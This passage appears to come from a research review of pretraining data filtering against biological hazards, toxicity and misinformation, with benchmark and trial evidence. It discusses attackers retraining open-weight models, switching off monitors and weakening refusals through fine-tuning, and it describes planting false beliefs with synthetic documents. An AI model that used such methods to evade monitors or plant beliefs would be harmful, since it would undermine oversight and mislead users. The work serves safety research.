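The same thing happens when the model itself finds the text through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could have read the page directly, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single abstract but much less so for an agent that reads hundreds of papers, because the agent then helps by choosing, combining and explaining them.

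Filtering can help even when a model can search, because every existing safeguard is imperfect. If a monitor misses one request in a hundred, making the model look up the answer reduces the harm, since each search is another chance to catch the request. Some critics who conclude that filtering is pointless for such models consider only a reliable safeguard, which would stop the model from using dangerous text whether it found or remembered it, or no safeguard at all, in which case the filter wouldn't help. The developer of a closed model could also give vetted scientists a library of the missing documents and block it for everyone else. With an open-weight model, the attacker controls the searches and can switch off any monitor, so the filter protects only the information that the attacker can't find.

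### Working it out from what remains

A model can also regain removed knowledge without anyone supplying it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could reconstruct censored facts from hints scattered across its training documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning.

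The distance to one known city places the unnamed city on a circle, the distance to a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually identifies it. The model had also learned about Paris in pretraining, so it only had to connect the hints to a place it knew. A hazard filter that removes only the most explicit documents could similarly leave a model with background knowledge that it can connect to hints. Removing the whole subject leaves the model with far less of that knowledge.

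A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), examines a related skill, in which a model uses facts from earlier training documents to interpret later examples. It also cites evidence that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behavior. These experiments establish that models make inferences across documents, but not that a model can rebuild a body of technical knowledge that a filter removed.

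Studies of biological models come closer to testing that. In the protein study, the narrower filters reduced a 650-million-parameter model's performance mainly on the virus families they removed. The model evidently did not make up for the missing data by learning from the remaining viruses. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that genome models can rapidly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, such as by generalizing from one species to another in the same genus. A genus is a much narrower group than a family, so the two results are consistent. Filtering is probably least effective when it excludes a few species but leaves their close relatives in the data.

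Harmless data can also restore part of an ability that filtering removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins alone, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That gain was equal to 63% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Part of the suppressed ability was a general skill that the model could learn from non-viral proteins, and the rest seems to have required data on viruses.

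A capable enough model could work out all of this hazardous knowledge from ordinary science, as people once did. No filter can rule this out without removing the ordinary science as well. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

Rathi and Radford reply that filtering would remain useful even then. A model that has to derive a dangerous answer must reason about the subject at length, which gives monitoring software much more to detect than the few lines a model needs to state an answer it remembers. Derivation also takes more computing and can fail at any step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would get a 20-step derivation entirely right only about 36% of the time.

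A model can lower that failure rate by checking its work, but how well this succeeds depends on the subject. It can verify a mathematical proof entirely on a computer. Many practical procedures, however, depend on quantities that somebody had to measure, and reasoning can't replace the measurement. The reply about visibility holds only if the model writes down its reasoning and somebody monitors it, and nobody monitors an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately.

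### From 7 billion parameters to the frontier

Not counting Anthropic's, whose exact size is undisclosed, the filtered text and protein models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters. They also took far less computation to train than the frontier systems of late 2026. O'Brien and colleagues' models each took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Mohri and colleagues cite a figure of $5 \times 10^{26}$ for the largest training runs. That is more than 20,000 times as many operations as O'Brien and colleagues' models took, and about a million times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest models took.

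The discouraging results are the most likely to hold for larger models. If a 6.9-billion-parameter model can use a hazardous passage in its prompt, a frontier model surely can, since larger models are better at using the text they are given. Retraining a larger model to restore the knowledge will cost more, but the trend so far gives no reason to expect the cost to approach that of training the model from scratch.

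Filtering became more effective as the text and protein models got larger, which is decent evidence that the trend continues at somewhat larger sizes. But it could reverse in much larger models, and Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Even if the trend continues, a growing slowdown doesn't mean that the model knows less. If a filter slowed a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations by a factor of 30, as document filtering did at 1.8 billion parameters, the model would still be as good on the target subject as an unfiltered one trained with $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, over 700 times what O'Brien and colleagues used. With a slowdown of 7,000, it would match an unfiltered model trained with about three times what they used. The slowdown should be larger at that scale if the trend holds, so these are rough lower estimates of the filter's effect.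 But an attacker cares about how much the model knows, and a filtered frontier model could easily know more about the forbidden subject than the unfiltered models in these experiments did.

The evidence is also limited to subjects with their own vocabulary. Casper and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity. A model can be a good general assistant without most virology, but it is much harder to see what a developer could remove to prevent hacking without also making the model worse at programming.

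## When is it better to mark or alter a document than to remove it?

When dangerous and useful knowledge are hard to separate, a developer may prefer to keep a document but label or rewrite it to change what the model learns from it. Some researchers also argue that removal can backfire, because a model that has never seen bad material can't recognize and reject it.

### Toxic text

The first evidence for this view concerned toxic text, such as insults, threats and attacks on ethnic or religious groups. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets filtered in different ways. The models trained with the strictest toxicity filters wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. Removing the *least* toxic documents from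 the training data produced the models that were best at identifying it. Quality filtering also improved identification but made the models write more toxic text.

Strict filters also leave less text to train on (61% of one dataset at the strictest setting), which could itself make a model worse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean web text constant and adding toxic text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The toxic text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained models with about a billion parameters, then tried several ways of making them less toxic. One method, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. Another, preference training, teaches the model to favor the better of two answers.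 The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and the loss on ordinary text, which rises if a treatment damages the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Toxicity: clean data | Toxicity: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean data | Loss: 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
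| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic than it after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and the weak steering did much less damage. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the 4chan model with weak steering only matched the clean model with medium steering. With steering, the benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training text was toxic.

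Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A pattern's entanglement is 0 if its direction in the model is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as the pattern became more common in the training data. If toxic text is rare, pushing a model away from toxicity may therefore disturb unrelated concepts too. The evidence from the billion-parameter models is weaker. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from a model's internal activity were only about one percentage point more accurate, on average,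 for a model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on clean data.

Toxic training data helped less against adversarial prompts. With strong steering, these prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 10% toxic text and 46% of the time against the one trained only on clean text. The test used 200 prompts, so the gap could be due to chance.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 to 5 for safety risk and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. All the models seemed safe after refusal training, so the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless math problems, which can weaken refusals, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on the raw text and 43.8% for one trained only on text that scored 0. They conclude that "filtering for safety alone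 increases risk", but the comparison is between two models that differed by only five percentage points.

Altering the unsafe text had a larger effect. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe pages lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. One rewrite turned a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. These gains seem to come more from examples of how to respond to bad text than from exposure to it.

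Rewriting works better for documents about history than for documents about weapons. A rewritten page about a lynching can keep the facts without the cruelty of the original, but a weapons document is dangerous because of its facts. A rewrite would have to drop those facts to remove the hazard, which amounts to removing the document.

### Tendencies and facts

O'Brien and colleagues accept that filtering toxic text can backfire, but they hypothesize that this applies only to propensities, not to precise facts that a model learns from a small share of documents.

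Their evidence on propensities comes from attacks on two models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered model resisted retraining little better than the unfiltered one and was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of compliance. This supports the claim that filtering does little against propensities. The claim that it works against precise knowledge rests on their biology models, which were four times as large and trained on different data. A cleaner test would remove toxic text and hazardous knowledge from the same corpus and compare the results.

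Rathi and Radford's medical experiments also test the argument that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it, which predicts that removing medicine would make refusal harder. Removing medical tokens instead made refusal training work better, but removing medical documents made it work worse. A third model, trained with masking, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

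Rathi and Radford suggest that the model trained without medical tokens has an easy task, because it only has to distinguish between words it has learned and words it hasn't. That distinction doesn't help with toxicity, since most words in an abusive post also appear in harmless ones. The document filter left medical words scattered through the rest of the corpus, which may be why the resulting model had no clear boundary to learn.

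So a model can refuse questions about facts it doesn't know, as the hypothesis implies, but perhaps only if those facts were thoroughly removed from its training data. The boundary it learns is also crude, because the filtered models struggled to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A developer could not easily train them to discuss one and refuse the other. The experiment checked for unnecessary refusals only on ordinary requests, but a model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar would be more likely to make that mistake on harmless questions about biology.

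### False claims with corrections attached

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately training models on false claims paired with corrections. They collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had found false, labeled each one as false and added a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 accurate questions and answers, so that false claims made up 5% of the examples, and used the mixture to fine-tune four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

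On average, the models rejected 76% of 200 new false claims, up from 46% before the training. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40% to 53%, and their MMLU scores barely changed. Raising the share of false claims to 20% of the examples lowered one model's MMLU score from 58.4% to 55.2%. The training was less effective on new subjects. Models trained on health claims alone rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political claims.

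The experiment doesn't establish that the labels caused the improvement, because Raza and colleagues didn't train comparison models on the same claims without labels, or on the corrections without the claims. Since every claim presented for correction was false, the models may also have learned to reject any claim in that format. Measuring how often they rejected true claims would have shown whether they had. The higher TruthfulQA scores suggest that such a habit doesn't fully explain the improvement.

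In pretraining, the position of the label should matter. Suppose a document consists of a label $c$ followed by a false claim with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$. Training on the claim minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

so the model learns to expect the claim after that label, which need not make it expect the claim elsewhere. If the warning comes after the claim, the model learns to produce the claim without any warning. Many debunking articles are written this way, with the rumor in the first sentence.

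Even a label in the right place may not work. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, for example by naming Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. They tested questions rather than training documents, but a model that often overlooks "not" might also overlook a label that says "this is false".

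Labeling pretraining text by toxicity has had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested two methods of marking how toxic each piece of text is and then prompting the finished model for nontoxic text. On one set of prompts, these methods lowered toxicity from 41 to about 20, but on another only from 31 to between 28 and 30.

Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. As the trained model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. Harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time with this method, compared with about 30% when the marker appeared only in fine-tuning. But the model that saw the marker only in fine-tuning had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages and refusals that had already lowered the rate to 20%. The advantage of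 labeling early is therefore probably smaller than the difference between 8% and 30%.

A model can also learn to treat a label as a sign that something is true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents that each begin with a false fact inside a tag. When the researchers later put a new false fact inside the tag, the model often treated it as true, and it did so more often when the training had included more facts. A label's effect evidently depends on the examples a model has seen with it, so a developer can't assume that a warning written for people will work on a model.

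Labeling also risks a worse failure than removal does, because if the label has no effect, the developer has trained the model on a claim known to be false. Removal is simpler and safer for most false pages, which contain little of value. Fact-checks and debunking articles are the main exception, since deleting them also deletes the correction. A developer could keep them and have a language model move the correction to the beginning.

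### Hazardous knowledge behind a marker

A label on hazardous text is meant to let the model learn the content but not reveal it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose a method for this, called Token Inoculation, in *Mark, Don't Erase*. It builds on inoculation prompting, in which training examples of unwanted behavior include an instruction to behave that way. The model learns to connect the behavior with the instruction, and shows less of it when the instruction is absent.

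Token Inoculation starts from a finished chat model and trains it further on 5,000 of WMDP's target papers, mixed with ordinary text. A special marker precedes each sentence that scores as hazardous. To compute the score, the researchers turn each sentence $s$ into a vector $e(s)$ that represents its meaning. They average the vectors of sentences containing keywords associated with hazardous work, which gives $\mu_h$, and do the same with clinical keywords, which gives $\mu_c$. The score is

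$$h(s) = \cos\big(e(s),\, \mu_h - \mu_c\big)$$

and sentences above 0.15, about 40% of those in the papers, get the marker. The model then trains on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker and the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal. The provider never inserts the marker for the public, so the model should refuse.

Lee and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training and with RMU, which makes a finished model process text on the target subject as noise. The table shows how a 14-billion-parameter model responded to open-ended questions. "Usable detail" means at least one of three language models classified a response as containing hazardous specifics.

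| Safeguard | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: usable detail | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

The virology questions come from MMLU and are harmless, so refusing them is a mistake. Token Inoculation refused fewer of them than refusal training did, but it still refused almost a third, and it let through about twice as many responses with usable detail. RMU almost never refused, but its answers were mostly wrong, and some of those wrong answers still contained usable detail. The differences in correct answers are small. Token Inoculation got eight more of the 166 virology questions right than RMU did, in a single run of each.

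A further experiment suggests that a model refuses more selectively if it knows more about the hazardous subject. Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the marked examples from 30% to 100%, while keeping the refusal examples the same. They measured selectivity as

$$1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

Refusals tended to be more precise in models that retained more hazardous knowledge, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. But the models with less knowledge had also trained on more wrong answers, which could have made their refusals less precise regardless of how much they knew.

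In the medical experiment, the model that knew the least refused the best, which seems to contradict this. But that model only had to separate health questions from everyday requests, which a model can do by noticing that a subject is unfamiliar. Token Inoculation has to separate hazardous virology from harmless virology, and that requires knowing something about the subject. This would also explain why the filtered medical models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another.

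To make these finer distinctions, the developer gives up the main benefit of removal, because the knowledge stays in the model's parameters. Token Inoculation works only while the provider controls both the model and the marker, and Lee and colleagues say an open-weight release would need other defenses as well. They also say the method adds no new hazardous knowledge, but it trains the model on hazardous papers and answers, some of which may be new to the model. Their comparison doesn't include a model pretrained on filtered text, so it can't show which approach leaves a closed model safer or more useful.

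Gradient routing is meant to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete before release. In ordinary training, any document can adjust any parameter. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Shilov and colleagues took up in 2025, masks some of these adjustments so that different capabilities develop in different parts of the network. Rathi and Radford note that the method might tolerate poor labels, because the model could in principle use a few labeled examples to learn which other text belongs with them. However, the model still learns from hazardous documents that a filter would have caught and removed, so the developer has to trust that the separation is clean.

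The developer of a closed model could instead give the public a filtered version and train the missing material back into a second version for vetted users. Rathi and Radford expect this to take much less computation than training the second version from scratch. Removal is clearly better than a marker for developers of open-weight models, because they lose control of whatever knowledge they leave in the parameters.

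### Planting false documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing hazardous documents with false ones, reasoning that if ignorance makes a model harder to misuse, false beliefs might make it harder still. In this technique, called synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes documents that support a false claim, and the developer trains the target model on them as if they were more pretraining text (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Researchers have used it to plant false claims about subjects such as cake baking and Roman concrete. A successful proof of concept by Anthropic's alignment team in 2025 prompted O'Brien and colleagues to try it as a safeguard at a larger scale.

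O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite WMDP's target papers in two ways. The weak version changed numbers, names and technical terms so that the text was wrong but still plausible to a non-expert. The strong version kept each paragraph's subject but replaced what the paper said about it with high-school cell biology, which made the result partly nonsensical. They mixed these documents into the final stage of pretraining.

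Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone. On multiple-choice tests, the false documents seemed to slow attackers' fine-tuning slightly. On other tests, they were more likely to raise the models' scores on hazardous biology than to lower them. A similar approach, training the models from *Safety Pretraining* to comply incompetently with harmful requests, was also largely ineffective.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't expect false biology to raise the scores. They suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biological language in general, which helped them guess answers from superficial clues. The rewriting may also have left some true facts in place, since the instructions for the weak version were to preserve common knowledge.

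They also suspect that the documents failed to produce coherent false beliefs because Claude altered each paper separately. Two papers that reported the same fact could end up with different errors, so the model would have no single falsehood to learn. This fits Krestnikov's finding that models learn consistent errors much more easily than inconsistent ones. A better attempt would first invent a consistent false account of the subject and then write many documents that agree with it. That is much harder to do for a whole field of biology than for one claim about concrete.

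If planting false beliefs worked, the model would give confident wrong answers to doctors and students as well as attackers, whereas a filtered model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. The false documents would also contaminate any public dataset that included them. The weak version is meant to look plausible to non-experts, so another developer's quality filter would probably keep it.

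## Which tests show that each kind of filter worked?

The false biology that O'Brien and colleagues planted seems to have raised some scores by making the models better at guessing. A score can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with the filter's purpose, so a developer needs to know what each test measures before interpreting its scores.

### Averages and worst cases

An accuracy filter should make the model right more often, so the obvious test is a large set of ordinary questions with checked answers. This test can miss a falsehood that affects only a few questions, as standard medical benchmarks missed planted misinformation. The developer should therefore also test the model on specific false claims that many people repeat, mixed with true claims in the same format so that the model can't pass by rejecting everything.

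The tests should also require the model to use the facts. The model that learned false capitals and then the true ones picked the right city in direct comparisons, but its answers were useless in a game that depended on the same facts.

For a hazard filter, the developer has to measure how much the model knows about the target domain, how much effort it takes to restore the missing knowledge, and how much useful knowledge of closely related subjects the model still has.

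Most of the tests for falsehood estimate an average, which is fairly easy to do. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions right, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, and more questions shrink it further. A hazard test has to find a maximum. Let $A$ again be all the attacks available to an adversary, and $T$ the ones that the tester tried. Then

$$\max_{a \in T} \text{gain}(M, a) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in A} \text{gain}(M, a)$$

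and nobody knows how large the gap is. Adding an attack to $T$ can raise the measured maximum but never lower it. One successful attack disproves a claim of safety, while a hundred failed ones only make the claim more plausible. O'Brien and colleagues accordingly describe the results of their own attacks as a lower bound on the worst case.

Neighboring knowledge is also measured as an average, and the choice of subjects matters a lot. O'Brien and colleagues used 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, an academic exam, to measure unrelated knowledge, and used high-school and college biology to measure harmless knowledge close to the target. They left out the other two, virology and medical genetics, because these overlap with WMDP, the benchmark for the hazardous knowledge itself. That is reasonable, but these are also the two subjects where the filter was most likely to remove something a doctor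 needs. Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on another.

### Guessing the longest answer

Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Their unfiltered model scored 53%.

Three larger language models answered from the options alone, without seeing the questions, to identify which questions had giveaway options. They scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas independent blind guesses would have produced about 20 such cases. Removing those 405 left a "robust" set of 868 questions.

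| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

Filtering lowered the score most on the guessable questions, which make up less than a third of the test but account for about 45% of the weak filter's total effect. Perhaps the filtered models had lost the biological vocabulary that helps in spotting a plausible option, or these questions are easier for a model that knows some biology. Either way, the drop on the full test could mix lost knowledge with lost skill at guessing. The strong filter also lowered the score more than the weak filter on the full test, but not on the other 868 questions. A developer who relied on the full test would therefore prefer the strong filter, which removes nearly twice as many documents from the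 final stage of pretraining.

Even the robust set contains some shortcuts. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three guessers, got about 696 of the 1,273 questions right from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 excluded questions leaves about 291 correct answers out of 868, or 34%, which is what the filtered models scored when they were shown the questions. Llama is probably better at guessing than the filtered models, which are a tenth of its size, but a score of 34% on this set still needn't reflect any knowledge of the subject.

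The other corrected version hides the options from the model. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions that make no sense without them, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, which left 1,076. For each possible answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, they computed how probable the model found it after the question $q$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

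The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division by $n$, longer answers would score lower because they are less probable, and this would replace one length bias with another.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, but the unfiltered model scored only 36%, about 11 points above chance. This version is hard for stronger models too. Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on far more text, scored 72% on the full test but 46% on this version. A score near chance is good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge only if an unfiltered model of the same kind scores well above chance.

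Another possible explanation for the filtered models' lower scores was that the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the models had trouble with the format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with terms from their keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

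### The best classifier and the worst filter

Pretraining a model just to test a filter is expensive, so developers first test the classifier on labeled documents. They usually report its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A classifier that flags every document has perfect recall, but if one document in ten is hazardous, its precision is 0.1 and its F1 is only 0.18.

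In the Anthropic project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had the best F1 score, 0.96. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after their small classifier, the combination was the worst of the three filters they tested by training models. It slightly raised the models' scores on hazardous questions, which it was meant to lower.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the labeled documents were the cause. Claude wrote all of them as answers to exam questions, and real web pages are much messier. A news story that mentions a dangerous substance in passing resembles neither the harmful nor the harmless answers, and written instructions may not make clear how to classify it. If the second step reviewed only pages that the small classifier had already flagged, most of those pages were also borderline cases, few of which were in this test.

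F1 also depends on how common hazardous documents are. Suppose a classifier has a precision and recall of 0.96 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, which means it wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. If only one web page in 1,000 is harmful, the same classifier flags about 40 harmless pages for each harmful one. Its precision falls to about 2% and its F1 to about 0.05, even though it still catches 96% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones.

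F1 can still be a useful guide if the test documents come from the text that the developer wants to filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested their medical classifiers on documents from their own pretraining corpus, and the classifiers with higher F1 scores were more effective filters.

The decisive test is to train two models that differ only in the filter. Chen and colleagues did this, filtering a larger pool so that both models got the same number of documents. Otherwise, the filtered model would also have trained on fewer documents. However, they seem to have picked their threshold using the same tests on which they report its success. Some thresholds will have done well by luck, so the chosen one would probably do a little worse on fresh questions.

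### Exam scores and help in the laboratory

WMDP measures a model's knowledge, but a hazard filter is meant to limit what a person can do with the model's help. By early 2025, models had begun to outperform biologists on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. It was unclear how much such models would help a beginner with laboratory work.

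*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had internet access and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model a procedure in virology. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

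The trial doesn't prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers also designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. From it they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

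Models of the same generation were far more helpful for biology problems solved on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of such problems. Those with access to models were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better by themselves. An accuracy ratio on written problems and a success ratio in a laboratory aren't quite comparable, but a developer who had seen only the results on written problems would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory.

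The manual skill that laboratory work takes, which text can't supply, is only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for the task of assembling DNA. The task starts with choosing the right pieces from a list, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 were originally counted as choosing correctly. But many of them had ordered extra pieces, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did. Their success rate at the bench was therefore about 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implies.

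The models had often given wrong advice, and the novices couldn't tell, so these errors limited a potentially hazardous ability. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could well find a larger effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Manual skill may also become less of an obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software. One of OpenAI's models wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot in a real laboratory used to assemble DNA. The researchers excluded attempts in which a model refused, so the scores reflect what the models can do when they cooperate. That is the right choice for testing a hazard filter, because refusals are easy to train out of an open-weight model.

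None of these trials compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either the company's own model, Beam, or another developer's model, Kimi K3. The plans written with Beam scored lower against a list of 14 requirements, but the two models differ in almost every way, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of any one decision about training data. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, which is a strong claim to base on a small trial whose results it describes as not statistically significant.

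If completion rates were like those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a laboratory test of a filter would need about 750 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 6% to 3%. Counting the steps that people reach would require fewer participants. An even easier test would give the questions that the novices typed in 2025 to a filtered and an unfiltered model and have experts grade the advice. This wouldn't capture how people react to an answer, but it would test the models on the muddled questions that beginners ask.

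METR estimates that the original trial cost $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. It suggests running such trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if the results are worrying. METR acknowledges that this works only if the developer can reverse a release. Developers of open-weight models can't, and they have the most to gain from a hazard filter, so they need their evidence before they release a model.

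### What each filter does to the other's test

WMDP measures accuracy by counting correct answers to science questions, and a hazard filter is meant to lower that count. Anything that makes a model more accurate about biology in general, including a good filter for false data, will therefore tend to make the model look more dangerous on this test.

Quality filters may have the same effect by changing what the model reads. If a quality filter keeps a share $k$ of all text and a share $h$ of hazardous text, the concentration of hazardous text changes by a factor of

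$$\frac{h}{k}$$

FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so $k$ is about 0.087. Suppose its filter keeps half of the hazardous text, much of which is scientific writing. A model trained on a fixed number of tokens would then see nearly six times as much hazardous text as it would with unfiltered FineWeb. The filter would have to remove 91% of the hazardous text to leave its concentration unchanged.

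The evidence that this happens is indirect and comes mainly from Rathi and Radford's switch from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu, which they made to get models with some medical ability. But educational filters also favor text that resembles exam questions, so some of the improvement could come from practice with exams rather than medical knowledge.

A direct measurement would compare how much of the same web text one hazard classifier flags before and after quality filtering. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The closest figures come from O'Brien and colleagues, whose keyword list flagged 8.42% of their web documents and 9.36% of a final mix richer in science. However, both sets had already been through a quality filter, since the web documents and half the tokens in the final mix came from DCLM. Running the keyword list on unfiltered pages would require only ordinary processors.

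A model trained with a successful hazard filter can also do badly on tests of truthfulness. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models gave few correct answers to common health questions. Rathi and Radford write that these answers were 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, but a figure caption gives a drop of up to 20 times, perhaps because the two numbers refer to different filtered models.

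The wrong answers differed, however. Some were circular, such as one that explained a red eye as the result of a red eye, and others repeated a single word. These are useless but unlikely to fool anyone. False answers that read well do the harm, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't distinguish them from the rest, since every kind of ignorance produces a score near 25%. A developer should therefore have the models answer in their own words and separately count the answers that are right, wrong but convincing, or admit to not knowing. A wrong answer is about as good as an admission of ignorance in the hazard test, but much worse for a patient.

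A general truthfulness score would mostly hide this damage. If 5% of its questions concern health and the filter lowers accuracy on those from 60% to 6%, the overall score falls by only 2.7 points, which a developer might attribute to noise.

### Four models, five tests

A developer can separate the effects of the two filters by training four models: one on unfiltered text, one with each filter alone, and one with both. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on the two hazard tests.

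| Model (invented scores) | Ordinary questions | Common false claims rejected | Neighboring biology | Hazardous knowledge | Hazardous knowledge after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 70 | 60 | 65 | 50 | 56 |
| Accuracy filter | 73 | 75 | 67 | 54 | 58 |
| Hazard filter | 69 | 57 | 61 | 28 | 45 |
| Both filters | 72 | 70 | 63 | 29 | 47 |

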